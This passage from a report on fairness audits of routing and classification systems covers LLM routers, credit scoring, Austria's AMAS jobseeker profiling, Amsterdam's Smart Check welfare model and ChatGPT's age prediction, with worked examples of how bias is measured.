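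Eloundou and colleagues note that even a realistic paired test misses differences in what groups ask about and how they write. A chatbot could ignore a stored age and still serve older people worse because it handles their questions badly. To detect that, the auditor has to compare results on questions that older and younger people actually ask.

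## Experiments on systems that choose which model or reviewer handles a request

When a router chooses which model answers, a group of users can get worse answers even if every model handles that group's questions the same way as everyone else's.

### How a router chooses a model

Most routers predict how well each model would answer a request and weigh that against the cost. RouteLLM, the router trained on people's preferences, chooses between a strong model and a weak one. As Moslem and Kelleher explain, it estimates the probability that the strong model would give the better answer. If the operator sets a threshold of 0.6, a request with an estimate of 0.7 goes to the strong model and one with 0.5 goes to the weak model.

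Operators can also choose the threshold to fit a budget. To send half of all requests to the strong model, they set it at the median score in a sample of traffic. How often a group's requests go to the strong model then depends partly on what other people ask. If other users start sending harder questions and the operator resets the threshold, the group may reach the strong model less often, even though its own questions haven't changed.

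With more than two models, a router can calculate a score for each and pick the highest:

Score = α × predicted quality − β × cost

Suppose a router scores each model as α × predicted quality − β × cost and picks the one with the highest score. A large model has a predicted quality of 0.9 and a cost of 1, while a small one has 0.7 and 0.1. With α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the small model scores 0.54 and the large one 0.52, so the router picks the small model. With α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, it picks the large model, which scores 0.71 to the small one's 0.62. A profile field can affect the choice by changing the weights or the predicted quality. For example, a company could give executives a higher α than students.

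*Opportunity Is Not Realizability* proves that routing by user attributes such as age can be more accurate than the best single model only if those attributes sometimes identify requests that another model is more likely to get right. If the strong model is more accurate for users of every age, a router that knows only their age can't be more accurate than sending everyone to the strong model. It can only save money, by sending some age groups to the weak model. A company that says an age field improves its answers should therefore be able to show which users another model serves better.

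### Gaps that appear without a profile field

Routing some requests to a weaker model to save money can widen the accuracy gap between groups, even if the router uses no information about the user. Suppose 20 percent of group A's requests are hard, compared with 40 percent of group B's. Both models get 90 percent of easy requests right, but on hard ones the strong model gets 80 percent and the weak model 40 percent. If the strong model handled every request, A's accuracy would be 88 percent and B's 86. If a router instead sends half of each group's hard requests to the strong model and everything else to the weak one, A's accuracy falls to 84 percent and B's to 78, so the gap grows from two points to six.

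In this example, B's requests reach the strong model twice as often as A's. An auditor who looked only at routing rates might conclude that the router favours B.

Routers can also misjudge which requests are hard. Moslem and Kelleher list text length, rare words, idioms and sentence structure among the signs of difficulty that routers use, and all of these vary with how people write. In *Register Bias in Complexity-Based Large Language Model Routing*, Koul (2026) tested a router that judges difficulty by length. It sent the shortest requests to a model small enough to run on a phone, longer ones to a mid-sized model and the longest to Claude Opus.

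Koul compared 37,704 sentences by learners of English with corrected versions of the same sentences. The router put the learner's original in a weaker tier than the corrected version 1,272 times and in a stronger tier 474 times. In the other 95 percent of pairs, both versions went to the same tier.

The shifts were more frequent for 279 short factual questions that software rewrote in African American English and Indian English. The router sent the Indian English version to a weaker tier 101 times and to a stronger one 34 times. For African American English, the figures were 68 and 42. Both kinds of rewriting left out small words, such as "did" in "when did X air", so the router treated the questions as simpler.

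A different measure of difficulty can reverse the result. When Koul replaced length with a standard readability formula, learners' originals moved to a stronger tier 2,194 times and to a weaker one 1,147 times, because mistakes and missing punctuation made their sentences look more complex.

Koul also measured the percentage of the 279 questions that each model answered correctly:

| Model | Standard English | African American English | Indian English |
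|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 19.7 | 19.0 | 17.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.9 | 32.3 | 25.8 |
| Claude Opus | 60.2 | 52.3 | 48.4 |

The strongest model had the largest gaps. Routing had no significant effect on accuracy. For Indian English, accuracy was 34.1 percent with the tiers the router chose and 34.8 percent with the tiers it had chosen for the standard versions. The models therefore caused most of the measured harm. Koul suggests that the questions were too short and too similar in length to show a larger routing effect. A test with so few questions could also miss a modest effect.

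A literature search found no audit of a model router by users' own gender, age, occupation or location. Koul's study comes closest, but it compares ways of writing and doesn't identify who the users are. A company could still copy its method cheaply, because an auditor only has to run the router to see whether rewording a request changes its tier, without paying for any answers.

### Sensitive subjects and the strong model

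The topic of a request can affect where a router sends it as much as the wording does. *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata*, published in October 2026, tested two open routers on exam questions in four sensitive subjects. RouteLLM chose between GPT-4 and Mixtral-8x7B, and notdiamond-0001 chose between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The threshold sent half of the other benchmark questions to GPT-4. The table shows how much less often, in percentage points, the sensitive questions reached GPT-4 than other questions of similar length. It also shows the result for an oracle with the same budget, which sends GPT-4 the questions where it helps most.

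| Subject | RouteLLM | Oracle | notdiamond-0001 | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 24.1 | 7.9 | 29.4 | 1.1 |
| Psychology | 42.2 | 8.5 | 12.8 | 2.3 |
| Human sexuality | 35.7 | 4.3 | 33.8 | 5.9 |
| Law | 40.7 | 10.6 | 32.8 | 1.2 |

Some difference in routing makes sense, because GPT-4's advantage over Mixtral was 5 to 12 points smaller in these subjects than elsewhere. But the routers' differences were 13 to 42 points, compared with 1 to 11 for the oracle, so GPT-4's smaller advantage explains only a small part of them. GPT-4 was still about 14 points more accurate than Mixtral on medical questions. If the questions that RouteLLM diverted were typical, lowering GPT-4's share of medical questions by 24 percentage points meant about three fewer correct answers per 100.

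This experiment compares academic subjects, not groups of users, so it doesn't show that any group of people gets worse service. But it suggests how a gap could arise. Suppose 30 percent of older users' questions are medical, compared with 10 percent of younger users'. If RouteLLM routed those questions as it routes the exam questions, older users' requests would reach the strong model about five percentage points less often.

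The study also found that, in real chats, RouteLLM sent medical requests to the strong model 33 percentage points less often than other requests of similar length, although the AI-generated labels that marked requests as medical were often wrong. The difference varied with the threshold. It peaked at 35 points when 55 to 60 percent of the comparison requests went to the strong model, but was 14 points when 20 percent did and 13 points when 95 percent did. An auditor should therefore test the threshold the company plans to use, and repeat the test if the budget changes.

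Both routers are old, and Not Diamond told the researcher that it hadn't actively developed notdiamond-0001 for several years. Newer products may behave differently, but some evidence suggests that they also react to the type of request. The study cites a 2026 evaluation of six commercial routers, most of which sent nearly all the questions from any one benchmark to a single model, largely regardless of difficulty.

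An operator can reduce these differences by setting a separate threshold for each subject and length band, with the aim of sending the same share of each subject's questions to the strong model. On the benchmark, this changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points and cut costs by 2 to 4 percent. Differences of up to 6.4 points remained.

Treating all four subjects as one group worked much less well. With RouteLLM, the share of medical questions sent to GPT-4 went from 24 points below the share for other questions to 14 points above it, while the share for psychology questions was still 14 points below. Similarly, equalising the routing rate for women and men could leave subgroups such as older women far from the average.

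### Learning a user's preferences

*PersonalizedRouter* (Dai, Feng and You, 2025) describes a router that learns from the answers each user has chosen before. It represents users, types of task, questions and models as points in a network and links them using records of past choices. A neural network combines information from linked points to predict which model will give the answer a user likes best. The router's input identifies the user but doesn't include the user's age, gender or occupation.

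Dai and colleagues simulated users to test the router on a large scale. GPT-4o wrote 200 user profiles, many of them defined by an occupation. Another language model, acting as a judge, read a profile and ten models' answers to a question, then picked the answer that this person would prefer. The researchers used three judge models with two sets of instructions each, and combining these six settings with the 200 profiles produced 1,200 simulated users.

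The router picked the judge's favourite answer 31.3 percent of the time, compared with 19.6 percent for the best rival method and 10 percent for random guessing. This is good evidence that the router can learn consistent preferences from past choices, but much weaker evidence about real occupations, because the profiles state each preference outright. One describes an engineer who likes simple, direct answers, and another describes a busy executive who wants concise ones. If the router sent engineers and executives to different models, it would be relying on GPT-4o's portrayal of these jobs, which may not match what real engineers want.

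The 1,200 simulated users also come from only 200 descriptions of people. Six users share each description and differ only in the judge and its instructions. All the users got questions from the same four public datasets, so the test leaves out differences in what real groups ask and how they write.

A preferred answer may also be wrong. Suppose the router learns that executives like short answers and starts sending their questions to a small model that is brief but makes more mistakes. The judge might still pick those answers, and the test would count each one as a success. Auditors would need to check correctness separately.

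Dai and colleagues also recruited 40 real people, who chose their favourite of ten answers to each of 80 questions. The router predicted 43.8 percent of their choices, compared with 41.3 percent for the best competing method. Both figures are averages over all 40 people, who are too few to compare by age or occupation.

A company with enough real users could test such a router against the fair use conditions. It could replace each person's history first with an average one, to mimic a generic router, and then with the history of someone from another group. If older users got more correct answers with either replacement, personalisation would be harming them.

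### Style instructions and errors on BBQ

Personalisation can also affect how a model answers questions about other people. Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *APM*, studied a method they call routing, although the same model always answers. A classifier predicts a user's preferred style from their earlier prompts and adds an instruction such as "be persuasive" to the next request. The researchers linked the simulated users' writing styles to preferences at random, so the classifier couldn't succeed by relying on stereotypes about who prefers which style.

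With Qwen-3.5-27B, 179 users got a better-scoring answer for every 100 who got a worse one. But the model's accuracy on the bias test BBQ fell by 14.1 percentage points, from 92.9% to 78.8%. Accuracy fell by 3.5 points with the smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

BBQ (Bias Benchmark for QA) tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when it answers questions about people. Spohn and colleagues used only the part about age. A typical question might describe a 25-year-old and a 70-year-old in a phone shop and ask which of them finds technology difficult. If the description doesn't say, the right answer is that there isn't enough information. Other versions include the missing fact, and the model has to use it even when it contradicts the stereotype.

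Spohn and colleagues report only accuracy, so the drop doesn't show whether the model became more prejudiced against older people. A separate bias score, like the one in *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models*, can measure whether the new errors follow the stereotype. Qwen's accuracy also fell by 4.5 points on difficult exam questions and 10.5 points on questions about common misconceptions, so part of the drop may be a general side effect of the style instructions.

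Qwen's BBQ accuracy still fell by 8.2 points when the researchers gave it each user's true preference, so wrong guesses about preferences don't fully explain the drop either. A company that adds such instructions should test for this side effect even if users like the new style. BBQ can't replace a comparison of user groups, because it concerns the people described in its questions. A model could do well on it and still give older users worse answers.

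### Which credit applicants get decisions that are hard to explain

Outside chatbots, one study does report routing rates by group. Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026), in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, audited a credit-scoring system with two parts. A simple scorecard makes a prediction from factors that staff can explain, and a machine-learning model then adjusts it in ways that are much harder to explain. For each person, the researchers calculated how much of the result came from the scorecard:

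Explainable share = scorecard's prediction ÷ (scorecard's prediction + size of the adjustment)

The "ML-driven" region contains everyone with a share below 0.7, and it is where a lender would find it hardest to explain a rejection to the applicant. The table shows the percentage of each group that falls in the ML-driven region, among 4,705 people from household surveys in four East African countries. For country, it compares the lowest and highest percentages.

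| Field | Lower rate | Higher rate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Women, 59.4 | Men, 59.5 | 0.1 |
| Location | Urban, 48.2 | Rural, 66.4 | 18.2 |
| Education | Secondary or above, 35.9 | Primary or less, 68.3 | 32.4 |
| Country | Kenya, 48.4 | Uganda, 70.2 | 21.8 |

An audit limited to gender would have found no disparity. Kanziga and colleagues also had data on age and type of job, which the system used as inputs, but didn't compare routing rates by either. If a lender sent the hardest cases to a human reviewer, comparing routing rates by group would show which groups have to wait for a reviewer more often.

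The system predicted whether people had a bank account, because the researchers knew of no public African data on loan defaults that recorded so many personal characteristics. The people in the data weren't loan applicants, so the gaps could be larger or smaller for real lending decisions.

The formula also contributes to the gaps. Suppose the adjustment is 0.05 for two people, and the scorecard gives the first a 60 percent chance of having an account and the second an 8 percent chance. The explainable share is 0.92 for the first person but only 0.62 for the second, which puts the second in the ML-driven region. Groups in which few people have accounts can therefore fall in that region more often, even if their adjustments are no larger. If the system predicted the chance of *not* having an account, the second person's share would be 0.95. Kanziga and colleagues acknowledge that the result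 depends on which outcome the system predicts, so an auditor should run the calculation both ways.

Women and men were in the ML-driven region equally often, but the system predicted that women had a bank account only 43 percent as often as it did for men. Part of that gap may reflect real differences in account ownership, but an audit of routing rates alone would have missed the gap entirely.

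## Evidence from public services: jobseeker support and welfare checks

Austria's employment service built a system to sort jobseekers by their prospects, and Amsterdam tested a model that chose which welfare applications to investigate. Outsiders have measured how both systems treated different groups. These cases provide better evidence of what happens when a routing decision determines who gets job training or faces a fraud investigation, which experiments with film records and invented chatbot users can't show.

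### How AMAS sorted jobseekers

In October 2018, the Public Employment Service Austria (AMS) announced AMAS, a system that would estimate each jobseeker's chance of finding work and help decide who got support. It sorted people into three groups:

| Group | Estimated chance | Planned support |
|---|---|---|
| High | Above 66% for 90 days of work within 7 months | Less, because they would probably find work anyway |
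| Medium | Everyone else | The most training and other programmes |
| Low | Below 25% for 180 days of work within 2 years | Fewer AMS programmes, with supervision by an outside provider |

The AMS argued that expensive programmes did little for people in the high and low groups, according to *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (2020), a study of the system's documents. In a customer information text, the AMS promised that help finding vacancies would remain available to everyone.

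AMAS had 96 models, because it made two forecasts for four types of jobseeker at twelve points during unemployment. Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter (2018), in *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell*, published the formula for one of them. It makes the short-term forecast for newly unemployed people with complete work records. The formula adds up a coefficient for each characteristic to get a score, s, and converts it into a probability:

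Chance = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s))

The baseline is an Austrian man under 30 who has only compulsory schooling, has worked steadily in services and lives in a region with a strong labour market. His score is 0.10. The table shows how his chance would change if one characteristic were different.

| Difference from the baseline | Coefficient | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 52% |
| Woman | −0.14 | 49% |
| Woman with care duties | −0.14 and −0.15 | 45% |
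| Aged 30 to 49 | −0.13 | 49% |
| Aged 50 or over | −0.70 | 35% |
| Health impairment | −0.67 | 36% |
| Citizen of a non-EU country | −0.05 | 51% |
| Production work | +0.17 | 57% |
| Apprenticeship or vocational school | +0.28 | 59% |
| Home in the weakest type of region | −0.83 | 33% |

Age, health and location had much larger effects than gender, but gender caused the most controversy. The formula also counted care duties only for women. The head of the AMS justified this by saying that care duties hardly affected men's job prospects.

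A lower score doesn't always mean less support. A young man with an apprenticeship, one earlier period of unemployment and a home in a somewhat weaker region scores 0.10 + 0.28 + 0.65 − 0.34 = 0.69. The earlier unemployment raises his score in this formula. His chance is 66.6 percent, which puts him in the high group. A woman with the same record has a chance of 63.4 percent, so she goes into the medium group and gets more support than he does. Near the lower threshold, a negative coefficient for women can push a woman into the low group, where she would get less.

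Holl and colleagues give the share of men and women in the high and low groups, and the *hit rate*, which is the percentage of forecasts in a group that came true. The other rows are calculated from those figures, which cover about 270,000 cases of men and 170,000 of women, all with complete work records.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| High group | 39% | 21% |
| Medium group | 58% | 74% |
| Low group | 3% | 5% |
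| Hit rate in the high group | 80% | 80% |
| Hit rate in the low group | 85% | 84% |
| In the high group but didn't find enough work, as a share of everyone | 8% | 4% |
| In the low group but found enough work, as a share of everyone | 0.5% | 0.8% |

The hit rates were almost equal for men and women, but men were about twice as likely to be wrongly placed in the high group, and women were more likely to be wrongly placed in the low group. An audit that compared only hit rates would have missed both differences.

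Hit rates also don't measure how many people a forecast misses. Suppose 30 of 100 jobseekers will find work quickly. A model that puts 30 people in the high group and is right about 24 has a hit rate of 80 percent and misses six of the 30. A model that puts only ten people there and is right about eight has the same hit rate but misses 22. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* makes this point with a similar example and notes that the AMS published no hit rate for the medium group.

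### Testing the model on young people in Vienna

*Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues, 2025) reports the first independent test of AMAS on real jobseekers' records. The researchers used a survey of people who had registered as unemployed in Vienna in 2014, linked to official employment records. They kept only the 678 who were under 25 and set aside 30 percent of them, about 204, for testing.

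AMAS had a separate formula for young adults, in which being a woman added 0.20 to the score and care duties subtracted 1.05. Being a woman lowered the score in the better-known formula, so anyone who had read only that one would have expected the same for young adults.

The model classified 67 percent of the young people correctly. That is no better than putting nobody in the high group, because about two-thirds of them didn't find 90 days of work within seven months. Only half of those it put in the high group found enough work, compared with 73 percent in the AMS's own documentation. Of the people who found work, the model had put just 15 percent in the high group.

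The study reports the differences between women and men as percentage points. Working back from its figures gives roughly these numbers of people in the test set:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Found work and in the high group | 8 of 32 | 2 of 36 |
| Didn't find work but in the high group | 10 of 50 | 0 of 86 |

Both gaps are about 19 points, so young women who needed help were more likely than young men in the same position to be put in the group that would get less of it. Women in the test set did find work nine points more often than men, but the model put them in the high group 19 points more often.

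The gap among people who didn't find work is unlikely to be due to chance, but with only 50 women in that row, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 30 points.

It is also unclear how much harm these errors would have done. According to *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, the AMS said people under 25 would keep full support whatever their group. Achterhold and colleagues had to rebuild the model from a published formula, which simplifies the procedure the AMS used. They also treated having a child as a proxy for care duties.

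Another problem is that caseworkers were already giving some people support when the data were collected. If young women found work partly because of that support, the model would learn to predict good prospects for them. Taking the support away could then make the forecast wrong.

Achterhold and colleagues tested several ways to narrow the gap. Setting different thresholds for women and men reduced the gap among people who didn't find work from 19 points to 4. Accuracy fell only from 67 to 64 percent, but the model wrongly put 11 percent of these people in the high group, up from 7 percent. By the same back-calculation, the rate fell from about 19 to 14 percent for women and rose from about zero to 10 percent for men.

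Much of the improvement therefore came from levelling down, and a separate threshold for each sex could itself be direct discrimination.

The study doesn't test whether using gender helped anyone, because it has no version of the model without gender. But the formula allows a check of envy-freeness. A young woman without children whose estimated chance is between 66 and 70 percent goes into the high group. If her record listed her as a man, her estimated chance would fall below 66 percent and she would go into the medium group. If the medium group gets more support, she would be better off recorded as a man.

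### The dispute over AMAS

The AMS mainly defended the model as a description of the "harsh reality" of the labour market. If employers treat women, older people and people with health problems worse, an accurate forecast will reflect that. The agency also said it had set the thresholds so that most mistakes would put people in the medium group, where they would get support.

Critics replied that an accurate forecast can still be a bad basis for allocating help. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* describes a possible feedback loop. If people in the low group get less training and find fewer jobs, people like them would get even lower scores when the AMS updates the model with their records. The model would then look accurate partly because its forecasts had influenced who found work.

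Johannes Kopf, a member of the AMS board, also defended the system by saying that the AMS was committed to spending half its resources on women and that women were underrepresented in the low group (Kayser-Bril, 2019, *Austria's employment agency rolls out discriminatory algorithm, sees no problem*). The figures from Holl and colleagues show that women were overrepresented in that group among newly unemployed people with complete records, although Kopf may have meant all jobseekers. *Ein Algorithmus für Arbeitslosigkeit* (Allhutter et al., 2021) reports that women with a migration background were in the low group much more often than men, which an average for all women could hide.

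The agency also defended AMAS as only a "second opinion" that advisers could overrule. But advisers had little time for each person and had to explain why if they overruled the system. Advisers in Poland, who used a similar system, hardly ever changed its classifications. Slides by the AMS (2020) also list exceptions to its advisers' authority, including cases where a further check disagreed with the adviser.

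Catherine Barnard, a specialist in discrimination law at Cambridge, told Kayser-Bril that the system probably broke EU law on sex discrimination and that the advisers' discretion "would be no defense". No court settled that question. Austria's data protection authority halted AMAS in August 2020, and the dispute that followed was about data protection.

The Federal Administrative Court sided with the AMS in December 2020, but a higher court ordered it to reconsider the case. On 1 September 2025, the Federal Administrative Court ruled that AMAS complied with data protection law because advisers kept full authority over decisions, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025).

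By then the AMS had already deleted its AMAS data and development work. It did so in autumn 2020 because of the authority's order, as The International's *AMS Wins Legal Battle Over Scrapped Job-Matching Tool* reports. Kopf put the loss at about €2.5 million and said the agency wouldn't revive the project.

### Smart Check's first model

Amsterdam's system, Smart Check, sent people to investigators rather than to training. Investigators could ask for bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes. More than half of the investigations found nothing wrong, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city hoped a model would lead to fewer investigations, catch more of the faulty applications and be less biased than its caseworkers.

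The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 variables, including previous benefits, assets and the number of registered addresses, to score each application. Applications scoring above 0.56 went to investigators. The city left out gender and nationality, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. It also removed age after objections from the Participation Council, a committee that included welfare recipients, but the council still wanted the city to abandon the project.

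Before testing for bias, the city had to decide how to measure it. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares four measures, using figures from the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged for investigation | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| *False positive share*: wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
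| *False positive rate*: wrongly flagged, out of applicants who didn't need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| *False discovery rate*: wrongly flagged, out of everyone flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. On that measure, non-Dutch applicants were 29 percent more likely to be wrongly flagged. The difference was 70 percent when measured by the false positive rate, but the model appeared to be harder on Dutch applicants when measured by the false discovery rate.

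These results differ mainly because about 60 percent of the non-Dutch applicants were labelled in the records as worth investigating, compared with 47 percent of the Dutch ones. That left a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants who could be wrongly flagged, which made their false positive share look better. If caseworkers had wrongly labelled some non-Dutch people as worth investigating, the measure would understate the harm even more.

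The false positive share is easier to calculate in a live system because auditors need to check only the flagged applications. For the false positive rate, they also need to know how many of the unflagged applications were correct.

The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts checked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30 percent more likely than Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14 percent more likely than women to be wrongly flagged.

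The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which few organisations do before replacing people with software. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, more often wrongly investigating women and Dutch nationals.

### Correcting the model by reweighting

Amsterdam tried to correct the nationality bias by *reweighting* the training data, which makes some past cases count more and others less. Achterhold and colleagues used the standard version of this method in their Vienna study:

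Weight = share of people in the group × share with the outcome ÷ actual share with both

In the data, 40.3 percent of people were women and 66.0 percent of people didn't find work. If gender and finding work were unrelated, 26.6 percent of people would be women who didn't find work. The actual figure was 24.1 percent, so each of these women got a weight of 1.10, while women who found work got a weight of 0.85. With these weights, gender and finding work are no longer linked in the training data.

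Amsterdam did something similar with nationality. Among applications that had needed investigating, it gave less weight to those from people with a non-Western nationality and more to those from people with a Western nationality. It did the opposite for applications that hadn't needed investigating.

The correction seemed to work. On the city's chosen measure, the model wrongly flagged applicants with Western and non-Western nationalities almost equally often. Internal tests suggested that it was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. Before the pilot, *Researchworthiness*, the city's public description of the system in the Algorithm Register, stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

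But reweighting had side effects. The original model already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and Lighthouse Reports found that the correction left them even worse off. The city hadn't checked for this. The gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants also grew.

When groups differ in how often their applications are actually faulty, an imperfect model can't make every fairness measure equal across groups at once. But corrections can sometimes improve several measures together, as some did in the Vienna study. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes too far in calling such a trade-off mathematically guaranteed.

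Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, also pointed out that correcting for nationality doesn't protect every subgroup, so the model could still be unfair to women with a migration background. He thought such biases would be hard to detect and that the city should stop the project.

### New bias in the live pilot

The city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. Women were 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch ones. Both differences were the reverse of those in the first model. Gender still wasn't an input, but other variables can carry information about it.

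According to Lighthouse Reports, the pilot also led to more investigations, and the chance of finding a faulty application was about the same as before. One likely reason is that the training data contained only people whom the city had already investigated. More than half of those cases had needed investigating, but caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of welfare recipients overall.

The share of a model's flags that are right depends on how many applications are faulty. Suppose a model flags 70 percent of faulty applications and 30 percent of correct ones. If 500 of 1,000 applications are faulty, it flags 500, of which 350 are faulty. If only 70 are faulty, it still flags 328, of which only 49 are faulty.

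Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of needless investigations, but it wouldn't necessarily have removed the new bias. Lighthouse Reports couldn't fully explain why the bias had reversed.

Chance may have played a part, but the relative difference alone isn't enough to tell. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women. If the model wrongly flagged 10 percent of men and 12.2 percent of women, a relative difference of 22 percent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the gap would run from about −1 to 5 percentage points, so the model might not be biased against women at all. If it wrongly flagged 30 percent of men and 36.6 percent of women, the relative difference would be the same, but the interval would run from about 2 to 11 points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

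The city's own account contradicts the journalists' account of the model's performance. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation concluded that the model seemed to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. In both accounts, the city couldn't rule out discrimination.

The alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot in November 2023. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte.

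### How journalists audited data they couldn't see

The journalists could examine Smart Check closely because the city disclosed the model, its code and its documentation. They could enter invented applicants and see how the model scored them. But testing the model for bias required the records of real applicants, which European data protection law prevented the city from sharing.

The two sides agreed on a form of remote audit, which Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes as the first of its kind to its knowledge:

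1. The journalists wrote the tests and sent the code to the city.
2. City officials ran the code on the real records.
3. The city returned totals for each group, but no individual records.

For each group, the journalists received the numbers of correct and incorrect flags, and of correct and incorrect decisions not to flag. They could use these four numbers to calculate all the measures in the earlier table, so they didn't have to rely on the city's choice of measure. They requested the numbers for eight ways of dividing applicants, such as by gender, citizenship or parenthood, and for the training, pre-pilot and pilot data, before and after reweighting. This allowed them to follow each gap from one stage to the next.

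With this method, an auditor can get totals for combined groups, such as non-Dutch women, only by asking for them in advance. Small groups may also need protection, since a total for three people can reveal something about each of them.

The auditor also has to trust whoever runs the code. Lighthouse Reports acknowledges that the city could have supplied false numbers, although it saw no sign of this and the results largely matched the city's internal reports. A bigger problem was that the city couldn't fully reproduce its own work. It couldn't recreate the original split between training and test data, and some results for the reweighted model differed from those in its published bias report.

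An organisation that wants to allow such audits should therefore save each version of the model, the exact data split and the code that produced every published figure. An auditor can also add invented records with known results to check that the code runs correctly, but this wouldn't prove that the organisation used all the real records.

### What a pilot adds to tests on past data

The Vienna study shows that an auditor can learn a lot without putting anyone at risk. Using a published formula and an existing survey, the researchers found that the model was unreliable for young people and made more errors of one kind for women. The AMS could have run the same test on far more records before announcing the system.

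But past data can't show how advisers would have used the scores. They might have corrected the errors, ignored the system or followed it without question. A live trial could have introduced AMAS in only some offices, then compared how much support each group received and how many people found work. The Austrian social ministry promised in *AMAS Arbeitsmarktchancen-Assistenzsystem* (2019) that outside researchers would monitor the introduction, but the data protection authority stopped the system before the planned national rollout.

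In Amsterdam, tests on past data were falsely reassuring. The city found a gap between groups in the pre-pilot data, corrected the model, and then appears to have tested the correction on the same data. Testing it on new applications might have revealed the new bias before the model affected anyone.

The city could have collected such a set by having the corrected model score applications in the background while caseworkers continued to make the decisions. Experts could then have checked every application that either the model or the caseworkers flagged, along with a random sample of the rest. Without the random sample, faulty applications that neither flagged would go unnoticed.

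A background test also lets a city compare the model with the existing process. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, which made a direct comparison impossible, although the Pulitzer Center describes a human reviewing the same applications. Without that comparison, a city can learn that its model is biased but not whether it is worse than the existing process.

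When Amsterdam dropped Smart Check, it went back to using caseworkers. According to the city's own analysis, they wrongly investigated women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, told the Pulitzer Center that this decision also had consequences for fairness. The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but postponed it several times.

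## Evidence from consumer platforms: age prediction, job advertisements and ride dispatch

Amsterdam disclosed its model and ran the journalists' tests on real records. Companies that run consumer platforms usually disclose much less, though their systems sort far more people. Outsiders have still learned something about ChatGPT's age prediction, Facebook's delivery of job adverts and the software that assigns rides at the Chinese ride-hailing company DiDi.

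### ChatGPT's age prediction and its two errors

In January 2026, OpenAI began using a model to estimate which ChatGPT accounts belong to people under 18. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the model uses the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day it is active and usage patterns over time. If the model estimates that the user is a minor, ChatGPT limits content such as gore, sexual or romantic role play and advice on extreme dieting. When OpenAI isn't confident about someone's age or has too little information, it applies these limits by default.

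In August 2026, the company turned the limits into a separate version. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this version is now automatic for everyone who gives an age from 13 to 17 and anyone the model predicts is under 18. The chatbot in this version shouldn't use romantic language, call itself a friend or imply that it has feelings, and it reminds people to take breaks more often. An adult wrongly placed in the teen version therefore loses more than a misclassified adult did in January.

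An updated age estimate can also move someone from the adult version to the teenage one, according to OpenAI's current help page.

The system can make two kinds of error, and different people bear them:

| Error | Who bears it | What happens | How it comes to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor classed as an adult | Teenagers and their families | The extra protections are missing | Seldom, since a teenager has little reason to report it |
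| Adult classed as a minor | Adults | Some content and features disappear until the user proves their age | When the user notices and appeals |

The main public figure for the first error comes from a Wall Street Journal report. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, the Journal found that the system had at times misclassified about 12 percent of minors as adults. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI* gives the same figure without "at times". Neither article explains how OpenAI measured the rate or whose accounts it tested.

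ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week, so a 12 percent error rate across all of them would put about 12 million minors in the adult version. The error mattered more because OpenAI was planning an adult mode with erotic text chats. The company postponed that mode indefinitely in March 2026, partly because of internal concerns and technical problems.

The rate may also be much higher for some groups, such as teenagers who write in a language the model handles badly or who share an account with a parent, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it is.

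### Adults in the teenage version

The 12 percent figure covers only minors, and no comparable figure for adults has appeared. Because adults far outnumber minors, even a low error rate could affect many people. For example, imagine that 900 million adults and 100 million minors use ChatGPT each week, and the system correctly places 88 percent of the minors. If it misplaced 1 percent of adults, 9 million of them would end up in the teenage version and make up 9 percent of its users. If it misplaced 5 percent, there would be 45 million, about a third of its users.

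OpenAI can catch more minors by requiring stronger evidence that someone is an adult, but it will then put more adults in the teenage version. Its policy of defaulting to that version when unsure makes the same trade-off. That may well be the right choice, since a missed minor could come to more harm than an inconvenienced adult. But the policy burdens adults whose accounts give the model little evidence of their age, and they may not be a random sample of adults.

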